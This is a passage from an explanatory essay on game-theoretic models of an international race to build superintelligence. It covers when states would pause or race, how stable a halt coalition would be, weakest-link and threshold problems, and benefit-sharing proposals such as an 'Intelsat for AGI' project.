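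The general thresholds, with B = (1 − s) / σ and Q for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, are

- if the rival pauses: C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1
- if the rival races: C ≥ [s × W / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

With s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, these are roughly 5.18Q − 1 and 19.7Q − 1. Both then depend only on how likely the rival is to win.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
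|---|---|---|
| Either state, no gap | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |
| Frontrunner, gap of 0.2 | any C (threshold below 0) | C above 1.4 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds", according to which outcomes are stable. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, it is stable for both states to pause or for both to race, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

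When the two states are equal, a C below 1.6 gives Preemption, 1.6 to 8.9 gives Trust, and anything higher gives Safe Harmony. Preemption between equals is a true prisoner's dilemma. With a gap of 0.2, Preemption ends at a C of 1.4, Subversion runs from 1.4 to 3.6, and both states pause above 3.6. Trust disappears once the gap passes about 0.13, where the frontrunner would win 79 percent of the time. This is because a frontrunner with that large a lead would pause on its own before the laggard was willing to join it.

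### Why the laggard is harder to bring in

The laggard gives up much more by pausing than the frontrunner does. When both pause, the frontrunner keeps its 88 percent chance of winning and no longer risks losing control, so it has little to gain by racing. The laggard has a 12 percent chance, which it could triple by racing while the frontrunner waits.

Subversion therefore describes a weakness of any halt agreement that includes the frontrunner but not the laggard, because the frontrunner's compliance gives the laggard an opportunity to gain by racing. At C = 2, the gap between total defeat and catastrophe is twice the gap between total defeat and victory. Even so, a laggard outside the agreement could expect a payoff of 0.21 by racing and only 0.12 by pausing.

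A frontrunner that keeps racing is no better at persuading the laggard to pause. If the laggard pauses alone, the chance of losing control falls only from 15 to 14.6 percent, because the frontrunner would probably win anyway. The laggard would give up most of its small chance of victory for almost no gain in safety, so the threshold rises to 16.4. For the same reason, a joint project that was itself rushing towards superintelligence would struggle to persuade outsiders to stop on safety grounds.

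Members could instead make losing less bad. If the loser could count on about a third of the winner's payoff, whether or not it had raced, the laggard would pause at C = 2. If the frontrunner gave a share only to a laggard that had paused, a tenth would be enough, because the laggard would lose that share by racing. In this example, a much smaller benefit is enough to secure restraint if only members receive it.

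All this depends on several assumptions, and some of them matter more than others.

The model assumes that both states expect the same harm from a loss of control (C). Suppose the frontrunner thinks it would be fairly mild (C = 1) and the laggard thinks it would be severe (C = 5). Each would then pause if it expected the other to pause, and race if it expected the other to race. Their disagreement brings back the trust problem that the gap had removed, and the laggard is no longer the only obstacle.

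Another assumption in the model is that a pausing state can still win. Its "moratorium" is slow, careful development that ends with somebody, usually the frontrunner, building superintelligence safely. Under a strict halt, nobody would build it. Suppose that each state values such a halt at 0.5 and that a racer is certain to win against a rival that has stopped. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C to either state, and both prefer the halt once C passes 2.3. The laggard is no harder to persuade than the frontrunner, because a lead doesn't help a state that has stopped. A laggard thus has good reason to ask what happens when the halt ends, since the original model applies again if the frontrunner resumes from its old position.

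The states also move only once, so neither can respond to cheating. If the frontrunner could detect a breach immediately and was sure to resume racing, the laggard would be choosing between both states pausing (0.12) and both racing (0.10 − 0.15C), and would pause at any C. But the frontrunner might not carry out the threat. At C = 2, it expects 0.45 from racing again and 0.51 from continuing to pause, so a worried frontrunner would be tempted to let the cheating continue. It would need a response that harms it less than racing again.

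Roussel and colleagues expect restraint to become harder with more than two players, in line with the 2013 results. Greater uncertainty makes restraint easier. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the laggard's thresholds from 3.6 and 16.4 to 1.6 and 3.6, because racing then adds less to its chance of winning. The model also uses 15 percent as both the danger of racing and the speed that a racer gains. In reality, a state might rush and gain little speed, or gain a lot at small risk.

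### When the leader is the reluctant one

In a different model, the difficulty is on the other side. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider an agreement that relies on special AI chips. Each chip would have a secure processor that could prove how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses. In an appendix, they ask when two rival powers would keep to such an agreement and whether they would enter it.

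They set the value of living under the agreement at 1 for each side. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. Winning is worth U(W), which is more than 1 if a state would rather dominate than share power. A state stays in the agreement if

U(W) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (its chance of winning if it breaks out first) < 1

For example, they suppose that U(W) is at most 1.5 and that an unrestrained race has at least a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. With exactly those values, a state would keep to the agreement as long as its chance of winning was below 74 percent. Fast detection should keep that chance nearer to 50 percent, since the other side could respond before the cheating state had gained much of a lead.

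Entry differs because one state may already be well ahead. Aarne and Petrie say that even an 80 percent favourite might still gain by joining, given plausible values. Their own example falls slightly short of this. At 10 percent danger, the favourite can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, a little more than the agreement offers. It would join if the danger were above about 17 percent. Above 33 percent, even a state certain of winning would prefer the agreement. (The paper gives this last threshold as 1 / U(W), or 67 percent, but its inequality implies 1 − 1 / U(W).)

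The laggard has a 20 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of only 0.27 from racing, so it strongly prefers the agreement. It can offer concessions that make membership worth more than 1.08 to the leader. Giving up 0.1 of its payoff under the agreement would leave it with 0.9, more than three times what it expects from racing.

The laggard resists a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model but pleads for a deal in Aarne and Petrie's, mainly because the models differ on what restraint leaves each side with. In the first, a pause preserves the frontrunner's lead and makes its victory safe. In the second, the agreement preserves a rough balance of power, so the leader gives up its lead and the laggard escapes probable defeat. The timing of the response also differs. The laggard in the first model races while its rival waits, whereas in the second any detected breach sends both sides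 back to racing.

A government behind in AI therefore has a strong reason to join an agreement that would stop the frontrunner from turning its lead into dominance, but only a weak reason to join one that just makes the frontrunner's victory safer. The frontrunner prefers the second kind of agreement, so terms that attract one government may put off the other.

The entry analysis probably makes agreement look somewhat too easy. It concedes that most states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines, but its model treats both as equally bad. Correcting this makes racing more tempting, since a loser would keep something. The result is also sensitive to U(W), the value of winning. If U(W) were 2, the cut-off would fall from 74 to 56 percent. Aarne and Petrie estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued every extra piece of territory and wealth equally.

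### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are more pessimistic. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, they expect incentives to favour acceleration until governments design ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

The model has two identical countries, so neither starts behind. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build artificial general intelligence gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, which represents accidents, misuse and conflict.

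A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > shared cost

and a coordination game if the shared cost is the larger. The report does not estimate any of these quantities, so its title describes only one of the two possible results.

RAND's model and the Roussel model disagree less than they seem to. Both put the line between a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game where catastrophe is somewhat worse than victory is good. In the Roussel model, a state that races alone against an equal wins 82 percent of the time, which corresponds to x = 0.18. If A − B is 1, RAND's line is then at a shared cost of 0.32. At a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, the loss from catastrophe would have to be about 2.1 to reach that line, not far from the C of 1.6 at which equals begin to pause together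 in the Roussel model.

The Abraham and Roussel models differ on what a state should do when its rival is already racing. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, one accelerating country exposes both to the full danger, so the other adds none by accelerating too. Accelerating is then always the best response, however great the danger. In the Roussel model, the danger comes only from the winner, so a cautious state that still has a good chance of winning makes the world safer and may reasonably pause alone.

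| Model | If both hold back | If one side races | Harder to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | The frontrunner probably still wins, safely | Danger arises only if the racer wins | Laggard |
| Aarne and Petrie | The balance of power lasts | The other side races too once it finds out | Frontrunner |
| Abraham and colleagues | Each has an even chance of winning, safely | Both bear the full cost | Neither, as they are identical |

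Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with AGI failing to arrive in each round with probability p. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns on their ordinary AI products. If each picks one pace and keeps to it, restraint is stable when

[(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − shared cost] < return from the baseline pace − return from accelerating alone

Suppose accelerating is tempting and the second bracket equals 0.2. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a state needs to gain only 0.02 more per round from the baseline pace than from accelerating to hold back. At a 50 percent chance, it needs to gain 0.2 more. So when accelerating is tempting, the temptation grows as AGI gets nearer. But if the shared cost is large enough to make the bracket negative, a nearer AGI strengthens restraint instead.

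That condition may be hard to meet, since faster development usually brings in more money in the meantime. A country could also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other did so once. The threat works only if the country making it can detect the breach and respond before AGI arrives.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the premises used to justify a race are reasons not to race. Those premises are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. If so, a system able to overwhelm every army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. It could bring such an advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. A small group that commanded the system could also overpower its own country's institutions, so a democracy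 that won the race might not remain one. Together with the danger of a preventive attack, these risks could make even victory a poor result.

On this view, both great powers would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and each would race only because it expected the other to. The paper illustrates this with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. If mutual cooperation were worth only 3, that chance would have to be at least one in two. So the worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less reliable inspections need to be.

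Katzke and Futerman also show how fear alone can start a race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back, with results just as bad for America. A government concerned only with national survival would build superintelligence because the risk is lower. Credible evidence that China had stopped would remove that reason.

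The race models provide the best reply to this argument. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a "non-negligible" probability of disaster is enough to make both powers prefer restraint. But under RAND's inequality, the expected harm must also outweigh what a state gains by racing alone. The invented payoffs assume that it does, and they are the same for both states. In the Roussel model, a large gap between the states means they are no longer in a trust game. A laggard in Subversion races even when it is certain that the frontrunner will hold back, so reassurance doesn't stop it.

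The reply is much weaker if states want only security and restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. Winning would then be worth little more than the present balance of power. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, U(W) would be close to 1, and any real danger would make cooperation the better choice, even for a strong favourite. The answer therefore depends partly on motives. A verified halt can reassure a laggard that fears domination, but a laggard that hopes to dominate, or that expects the frontrunner to win as soon as the halt ends, needs something more.

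Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that racing stops being the obvious choice as its drawbacks become clear. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, two cautious states get 3 each, two racers get 2 each, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. They first cut the payoff for two racers to 1 because a race carries catastrophic risks, then cut the lone racer's payoff to 3 because they doubt whether the winner could dominate. With these changes, a state whose rival holds back does equally well whether it races or not.

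That tie is not enough to secure restraint. If there is any chance that the rival will race, racing is still the better choice, because it yields 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that a rival's behaviour isn't fixed, because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, and one that holds back can influence its rival through deterrence or offers of cooperation. They leave open what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. Dung also co-wrote the Roussel paper, so the two works are not fully independent.

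The formal models don't include war as a separate choice, although a laggard facing defeat might prefer an attack to either racing or pausing. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. Adding this danger to the models would lower what both states get from racing and bring the game closer to one of trust. It would also make the frontrunner more eager to have the laggard in the agreement.

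Even in a trust game, states need a way to check compliance, and military rivals may object to what inspectors would see. *The Manhattan Trap* cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because monitoring that proves compliance often also exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to monitor than AI in general, because at present it would require enormous data centres that other states can observe from outside. States could also keep their military computing at sites that inspectors don't visit. Both advantages would shrink if developers learned to train superintelligence with much less computing power or to spread the work across many smaller sites.

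## States that cannot race and the temptation to free ride

The race models leave out most of the world's governments. Kenya and Moldova have no frontier programme to pause, so they give up no chance of winning by joining an agreement. Such a government may want the United States and China to stop work towards superintelligence and still decline to sign the treaty, because if the halt holds, its citizens are as safe as those of any member.

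A state that cannot race would still take on some burdens by joining. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a worldwide halt. Members would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI and accept checks on what their researchers do. The draft exempts safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars, which keeps the burden low for a country that mostly buys its AI from others. Monitoring non-members is more expensive. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects small countries to hesitate most, because this cost is large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence infrastructure. The monitoring burden is heaviest at the start, when there are many non-members to watch and few members to share the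 work.

### When a coalition holds together

No authority can force a state to join a treaty or remain in it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore asked how much a treaty could achieve if it had to rest on its members' self-interest. Economists who study this question use two conditions that go back to work on cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues in 1983. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, give the formal version. If S is the set of members and V_i(S) is what state i gets when those states are the members, then S is stable if it has both

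- internal stability: V_i(S) ≥ V_i(S without i), for every member i
- external stability: V_j(S) ≥ V_j(S with j added), for every non-member j

An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving on its own, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining on its own. Both comparisons take into account how the other members would react.

*Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty* (Boucher and Bramoullé, 2010) describes a simple model that Barrett published in 2003. States first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then do what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. Suppose there are 20 states, and each state that holds back loses 1 but gives every state, including itself, 0.3. No state would hold back alone, because it would lose 1 and gain only 0.3. If k states hold back, each of them gets 0.3k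 − 1 and every other state gets 0.3k.

| Members | Do they hold back? | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No, because each would lose 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | Yes | 5 | – |

Four members form a stable coalition. If one left, the other three would stop holding back, and its gain would drop from 0.2 to 0. A fifth state would gain 1.2 by staying outside but only 0.5 by joining, because the four would hold back without it. The full coalition of 20 is also unstable, because a state that left the other 19 to hold back would gain 5.7 instead of 5. The stable coalition yields a total gain of 20, against 100 if every state cooperated.

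Higher stakes don't enlarge the coalition. The stable size is the first whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit to each state, which here is four (1 / 0.3 = 3.3). If the benefit doubled to 0.6, two members would be enough to make restraint worthwhile, so only two would join, even though full cooperation would be worth 11 to each state. If the benefit fell to 0.06, 17 states would join, but even full cooperation would be worth only 0.2 to each. Barrett's 1994 models use different formulas but also suggest that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

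In the model, an outsider gets six times as much as a member, and nothing determines which four states have to be members. A government might therefore praise a treaty and hope that others sign it.

This result depends on outsiders gaining as the coalition grows. Caparrós and Finus point out that when outsiders lose instead, as when a trade bloc puts tariffs on their goods, most models predict that everybody joins. A halt agreement resembles the first case because it makes non-members safer too. Reserving benefits for members, or imposing trade penalties on everyone else, would make it more like the trade bloc.

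### Safety that depends on the least careful state

In the 20-state example, every state's restraint counts equally, so it doesn't matter which states hold back. Superintelligence is different if one unrestrained builder is enough to cause a catastrophe. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a single incautious project outside the agreement could nullify the sacrifices of every state inside it.

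Economists call this kind of safety a weakest-link public good because the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for everyone, just as a dyke protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. For superintelligence, only the states able to build it affect that level. Moldova's decision not to build it adds no protection because Moldova could not build it anyway.

Suppose five of the 20 states are capable, safety is worth 6 to every state, and restraint lowers each capable state's payoff by 1. If all five hold back, each of them gets 5 and the other 15 get 6 each. If one carries on, nobody is safe and the other four have held back for nothing. Each capable state is therefore pivotal, meaning its own decision noticeably changes the outcome for everyone. None of the five can free ride, because leaving would destroy the safety it wanted. The other 15 can stay out and free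 ride without doing any harm.

Among states with similar interests, a weakest-link problem is therefore much easier to solve than the original 20-state case. It is harder when one capable state is reluctant. If one of the five hopes to win the race, it might lose 8 by holding back, which would leave it 2 worse off even with perfect safety. It would refuse to join, and the whole agreement would fail. Caparrós and Finus show that agreements among unequal states fail for this reason unless members can compensate one another, but that with the right compensation even a coalition of all states may be stable. In this example, the other four gain 20 between them from the fifth state's restraint and need to give it only a little more than 2, perhaps as a larger share of AI's benefits.

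People do not always find this solution when it is available. In an experiment reported in *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025), players had the chance to form an institution. Several versions of the theory predicted that they would all reach the best outcome, but they did not, and only a model that allowed for imperfectly rational players could explain the results. That is discouraging for a problem in which one player's mistake is enough to ruin the outcome for all.

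The weakest-link picture overstates the harm done by a careless state that loses the race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard racing alone creates much less danger than a frontrunner racing alone, because the laggard may never finish first. The picture fits a long halt better, because a laggard that carried on would have time to finish. More states would also become capable of building superintelligence as better algorithms and hardware reduced the number of chips needed.

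### Catastrophes with a threshold

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), Barrett later asked whether fear of catastrophe could hold a larger coalition together. In his model, disaster strikes if countries' combined efforts fall below a threshold. If everyone knows the threshold, and the loss is very large compared with the cost of avoiding it, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. Each country will do its part if the others do, because its own shortfall would trigger the disaster. But if no country is making an effort, none has a reason to start, since one country can't reach the threshold alone. The treaty therefore has to get countries to choose the better outcome together.

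Barrett illustrates this with a laboratory game that Milinski and colleagues devised. Six players start with €40 each and may put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds, without communicating. If the fund reaches €120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, each has a 90 percent chance of losing it. Each player keeps €20 if everyone gives €20 over the game, but can expect only €4 if nobody gives anything. Five of the ten groups missed the target.

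Barrett attributes the failure to the rule against communication, and shows how a treaty could have helped. Suppose all six players agree to give €20 each, and one then withdraws. The other five can commit to giving €84 in total, which is €36 short of the €120 target. The player who withdrew can give the missing €36 and keep €4, or give nothing and expect to keep €4 on average. Staying in the treaty would have left that player with €20, so there is no reason to withdraw.

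When restraint also brings ordinary benefits, a treaty can prevent a catastrophe only if the loss would be severe. In Barrett's example with 20 countries, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, but countries can coordinate on avoiding it only if each would lose at least 420.5. Between those figures, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and the treaty fails. A country that withdraws still enjoys the ordinary benefits of everyone else's efforts, so it loses less by leaving.

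If loss of control is as terrible as many researchers fear, it could easily be severe enough to outweigh the temptation to free ride. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of a halt, wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that rational states would seldom need such threats if the race is a problem of trust.

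### What happens when nobody knows the threshold

Barrett considers uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be and about where the threshold lies. Uncertainty about the damage makes little difference in his model, which assumes that countries are neutral towards risk and so respond to the average loss they expect. Boucher and Bramoullé find that if countries dislike risk and are trying to limit a harmful activity, uncertainty about the damage tends to make members try harder but also to reduce their number. A smaller group already finds action worthwhile, so each further state has more reason to stay out. Better evidence about the danger could then bring more states in.

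Uncertainty about the threshold harms cooperation much more. It puts the countries back in a prisoner's dilemma, because each country's effort then changes the chance of disaster only slightly. A country that withholds its effort avoids the whole burden of that effort and bears only a small part of the added danger.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with groups of ten students. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. In a second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a fourth combined both uncertainties. The students could propose a group target and announce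 pledges before they contributed.

Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the loss, even when they did not know how large it would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, because each student had less to lose by holding back a chip. In a group that is exactly at a known threshold of 150, a student who holds back a €1 chip saves less than €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Adding the ordinary return of €0.05, the chip's owner gets back €0.20 of the €1. The ten students together get €2, so the group gains from the contribution, but the owner does better by keeping the chip.

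Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. Their theory predicts that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty is below a sharp dividing line and fails when it is above, and the students' behaviour strongly supported this. With the payoffs described above, the line is at a range about 16 chips wide, where a €1 chip just pays for itself, which is far narrower than the range of 100 to 200.

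Pledges also became less reliable. Groups that knew the threshold contributed roughly what they had proposed and pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, students pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then contributed less than they had pledged. They still contributed more than students who faced no threshold.

For superintelligence, the threshold would be the level of capability at which humans lose control. Nobody knows where it is, and experts can't agree on a range or on the odds within it. The students faced less uncertainty than this, and cooperation has been especially poor in experiments where players don't know the odds. An agreement could instead set its own limit. MIRI's proposal limits the computation used for training and lets the agreement's technical body revise the limit. A legal limit makes breaches easier to identify, but it doesn't reproduce the known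 threshold in the experiments, because a state that slightly exceeded the legal limit would probably survive and would know this.

The students, however, were ten equal players whose chips counted toward a shared total. A single capable state could cross the danger line by itself, so its restraint matters far more than one chip in 150, even if nobody knows where the line is. Uncertainty should therefore do less damage among a handful of capable states than among the students. The comparison is less encouraging for a state that can't build superintelligence, because its restraint matters even less than a single chip.

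The experiments also left out the prize for winning. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, note that climate games are about people's reluctance to pay for a shared goal, while the winner of an AI race gains a large advantage over everyone else. No student could get rich by pushing the group over the edge. Agreement among capable states is likely to be harder than the games with a known threshold suggest, especially for a laggard that hopes to win. (Han and colleagues also treat the danger as falling mainly on the developer that takes the risk, which is not true of loss of control.)

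### What a state without a frontier programme can add

A state that can't build superintelligence may still influence whether someone else can. Researchers, chips and money all cross borders, and a state outside the agreement can take in any of them.

A state that cannot race can contribute most directly by refusing to host banned research. Otherwise, a company in a member state could move that research to a country where nobody checks. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, this possibility alone gives members a reason to suspect one another of running secret projects abroad, and the suspicion could unravel the agreement. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful who relocated could help a programme outside the agreement disproportionately. The team's proposal would make it illegal for members and their citizens to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere, so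 a state that joined would also apply the ban to its own researchers when they travelled.

Some non-racing states can also deny chips to outsiders. Beyond the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, advanced AI needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. States that host large data centres could register their chips and let inspectors check how customers, including those abroad, use them. An outsider with a stockpile could continue for a while, but its chips would wear out or become obsolete, and an effective embargo would stop it from replacing them.

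Countries that have no chips to withhold can still help with inspections. Under MIRI's scheme, members share intelligence, interview researchers, offer asylum to whistleblowers and can demand an inspection within 24 hours over a credible concern. A small country could supply inspectors or take in an engineer who had exposed a secret programme. The United States and China might accept a third country's inspectors more readily than each other's, because each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying, although a third country could also pass on what it saw.

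Finally, states that cannot race would give the agreement legitimacy. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Most of that treaty's 191 parties had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, but their membership makes the spread of nuclear weapons a concern for the whole world, not just for the nuclear powers. With similar support, members of a superintelligence agreement could more easily justify action against anyone building superintelligence.

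The nuclear treaty also shows that states unable to race will join an agreement in large numbers, which the 20-state model does not predict. But the treaty's preamble affirms that all parties should have access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, so these states had more than safety to gain. Near-universal membership also did not stop North Korea, which withdrew and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions.

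### Whether small contributions matter

The objection is that most of these contributions are too small to change the risk. The MIRI team's own argument supports this, since the team thinks it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if the agreement included the United States, China and their close allies. Many of the dangers from outsiders would then disappear, because an outsider without chips could do little with a relocated laboratory. Once the main suppliers had joined, Moldova's membership would add almost nothing.

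Even better-placed countries may have little influence. Reed (2026), introducing an interview with Leicht, describes a strategy in which middle powers build on whatever remains scarce when intelligence is abundant. The United States would still have more leverage than they do and a reason to exclude them.

Forethought replies that the contest between the great powers could be close, since it is unclear which country will develop superintelligence first or win the industrial expansion that followed. If so, allied help could decide the outcome, and even a modest contribution would be very valuable to whoever received it. This is a good argument for Japan, Taiwan or the Netherlands, but a weak one for Kenya. It also concerns influence over who wins, which helps safety only if these countries use it to secure restraint.

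A better reply for small states is that the last haven to join can be as pivotal as the supplier, because the risk falls only when every haven has closed, whereas the effects of restraint in the 20-state model add up state by state. Suppose that ten countries could host a runaway laboratory and that its work would raise the chance of losing control by two percentage points. If nine of them refuse it, the laboratory moves to the tenth and the risk stays the same. When the tenth also joins, the risk falls by the full two points. With the supplier's figures from the participation condition, the tenth state gains 0.11 from that reduction and gives up 0.05 by joining.

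Membership by all ten states is then stable, because any state that left would reopen the haven and bring back the danger. It is also stable for none of them to join, because the first to do so would lose 0.05 and the laboratory would go elsewhere. The ten could escape this second outcome by agreeing that their membership takes effect only when all of them have ratified, so that no state bears the loss while the haven stays open.

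The two-point figure is invented, and it is probably too high as long as training a frontier model requires enormous data centres, because few countries have the electricity and security for one. If better algorithms let a laboratory do the same work with far fewer chips, a small state's signature would matter more, because an embargo would offer less protection and many more countries could serve as havens.

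## The benefits members are promised

If a state's membership would make nobody safer, the state will join only for benefits that outsiders don't get. In the participation condition, these benefits are the difference between v_in and v_out. A benefit that members and outsiders receive equally raises v_in and v_out by the same amount, so it gives no state a reason to join.

### What members can keep from outsiders

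Members can easily withhold access to the best models because, as Tech Policy Press points out, foreign customers use them over the internet and the models never leave the United States. But nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model once its developer has published it.

Governments can also control chips, because they are physical goods with few suppliers. US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 extend licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Singapore was not exempt, even though it had joined the American-led partnership Pax Silica by signing its San Francisco Declaration four days before they took effect.

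Members can reserve profits and votes for themselves by deciding who holds them. They can also limit which states receive a security guarantee, such as a promise to defend a country or never to use AI against it.

Published science and cheaper goods are much harder to keep from nonmembers. If members used AI to find a malaria treatment and published the details, laboratories everywhere could build on the work. If AI made their solar panels cheaper, foreign buyers would pay less too. Members could keep the research secret or ban exports, but that would also hurt their own scientists and companies.

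Early proposals for AI institutions offered some benefits that could be reserved for members and others that outsiders would also receive. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) expected states to join for influence over AI's direction, economic gains and greater global safety. A consortium can reserve influence for its members, but a small state would enjoy the extra safety whether or not it joined. Hausenloy and colleagues also note that the consortium could share its advances with each additional member at little or no cost. Sharing them with outsiders would cost just as little, so excluding outsiders would be a deliberate choice.

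*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests, as a more speculative option, that a "Frontier AI Collaborative" could offer countries membership and safe technology in exchange for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

Researchers now call such offers benefit sharing. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, defines it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and wider social benefits (Dennis, Manning and Clare, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, 2025). People who call for it often want to help poorer countries grow their economies or make their own technological choices, so recruiting treaty members is only one possible purpose.

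A summary of the study by Clare and colleagues distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits. These would work differently as inducements to join. Resources such as chips remain useful if relations later worsen, but a state that is behind could use them to race. The provider can switch off access, which makes it safer to give but riskier to depend on. Profits can go to countries with no AI industry, but only if the project makes money.

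*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals published since 2023, describes the main reason for a treaty as reducing risk, with shared technology as an extra inducement for states that are not at the forefront of AI. Citing Dennis and her co-authors, the review adds that sharing technology may also appeal to leading states that want more of the world market. The frontrunner might therefore offer outsiders some benefits for commercial reasons, without asking them to join an agreement.

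### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the fullest example of what a treaty could promise. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and eventually superintelligence. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that ran a shared network of communications satellites.

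The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence with one another, and the other four are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. Taiwan and China could join later, as could other countries and very large companies.

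Ownership of the project would be divided as follows:

- The United States holds 52 percent.
- The other eight founders hold 15 percent between them, or just under 2 percent each on average.
- All countries in good standing, including those that haven't joined, share 10 percent. Half of this goes out in equal amounts per country and half according to population.
- Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

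A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model using more than 10^27 computing operations without the project's permission and has not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Members accept the same training limit and also contribute money, goods or services.

| Benefit | Non-member in good standing | Member |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | Part of the reserved 10 percent | The same, plus a return on its own investment |
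| AI models | Paid access to those the project makes generally available | The same |
| Products developed by AI | Free to trade in them | The same |
| Sovereignty | A promise that nobody will use AI to violate it | The same |
| Newly valuable resources | A promise of a fair share | The same |
| Frontier chips | No right to buy | Right to buy |
| Influence | None promised | Votes in proportion to equity |

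The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so it could make them alone. Major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, include which company develops the AI, what limits apply to its values, when to release a model, who is in good standing and how to enforce the treaty. The United States could block any of these, including enforcement against itself.

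The other founders' protection depends on whether a major decision needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's main proposal requires both, so any four of the nine founders could stop a major decision. His draft treaty text requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies that buy shares would not get votes, so if they bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent. Under the draft text, it could then make major decisions alone.

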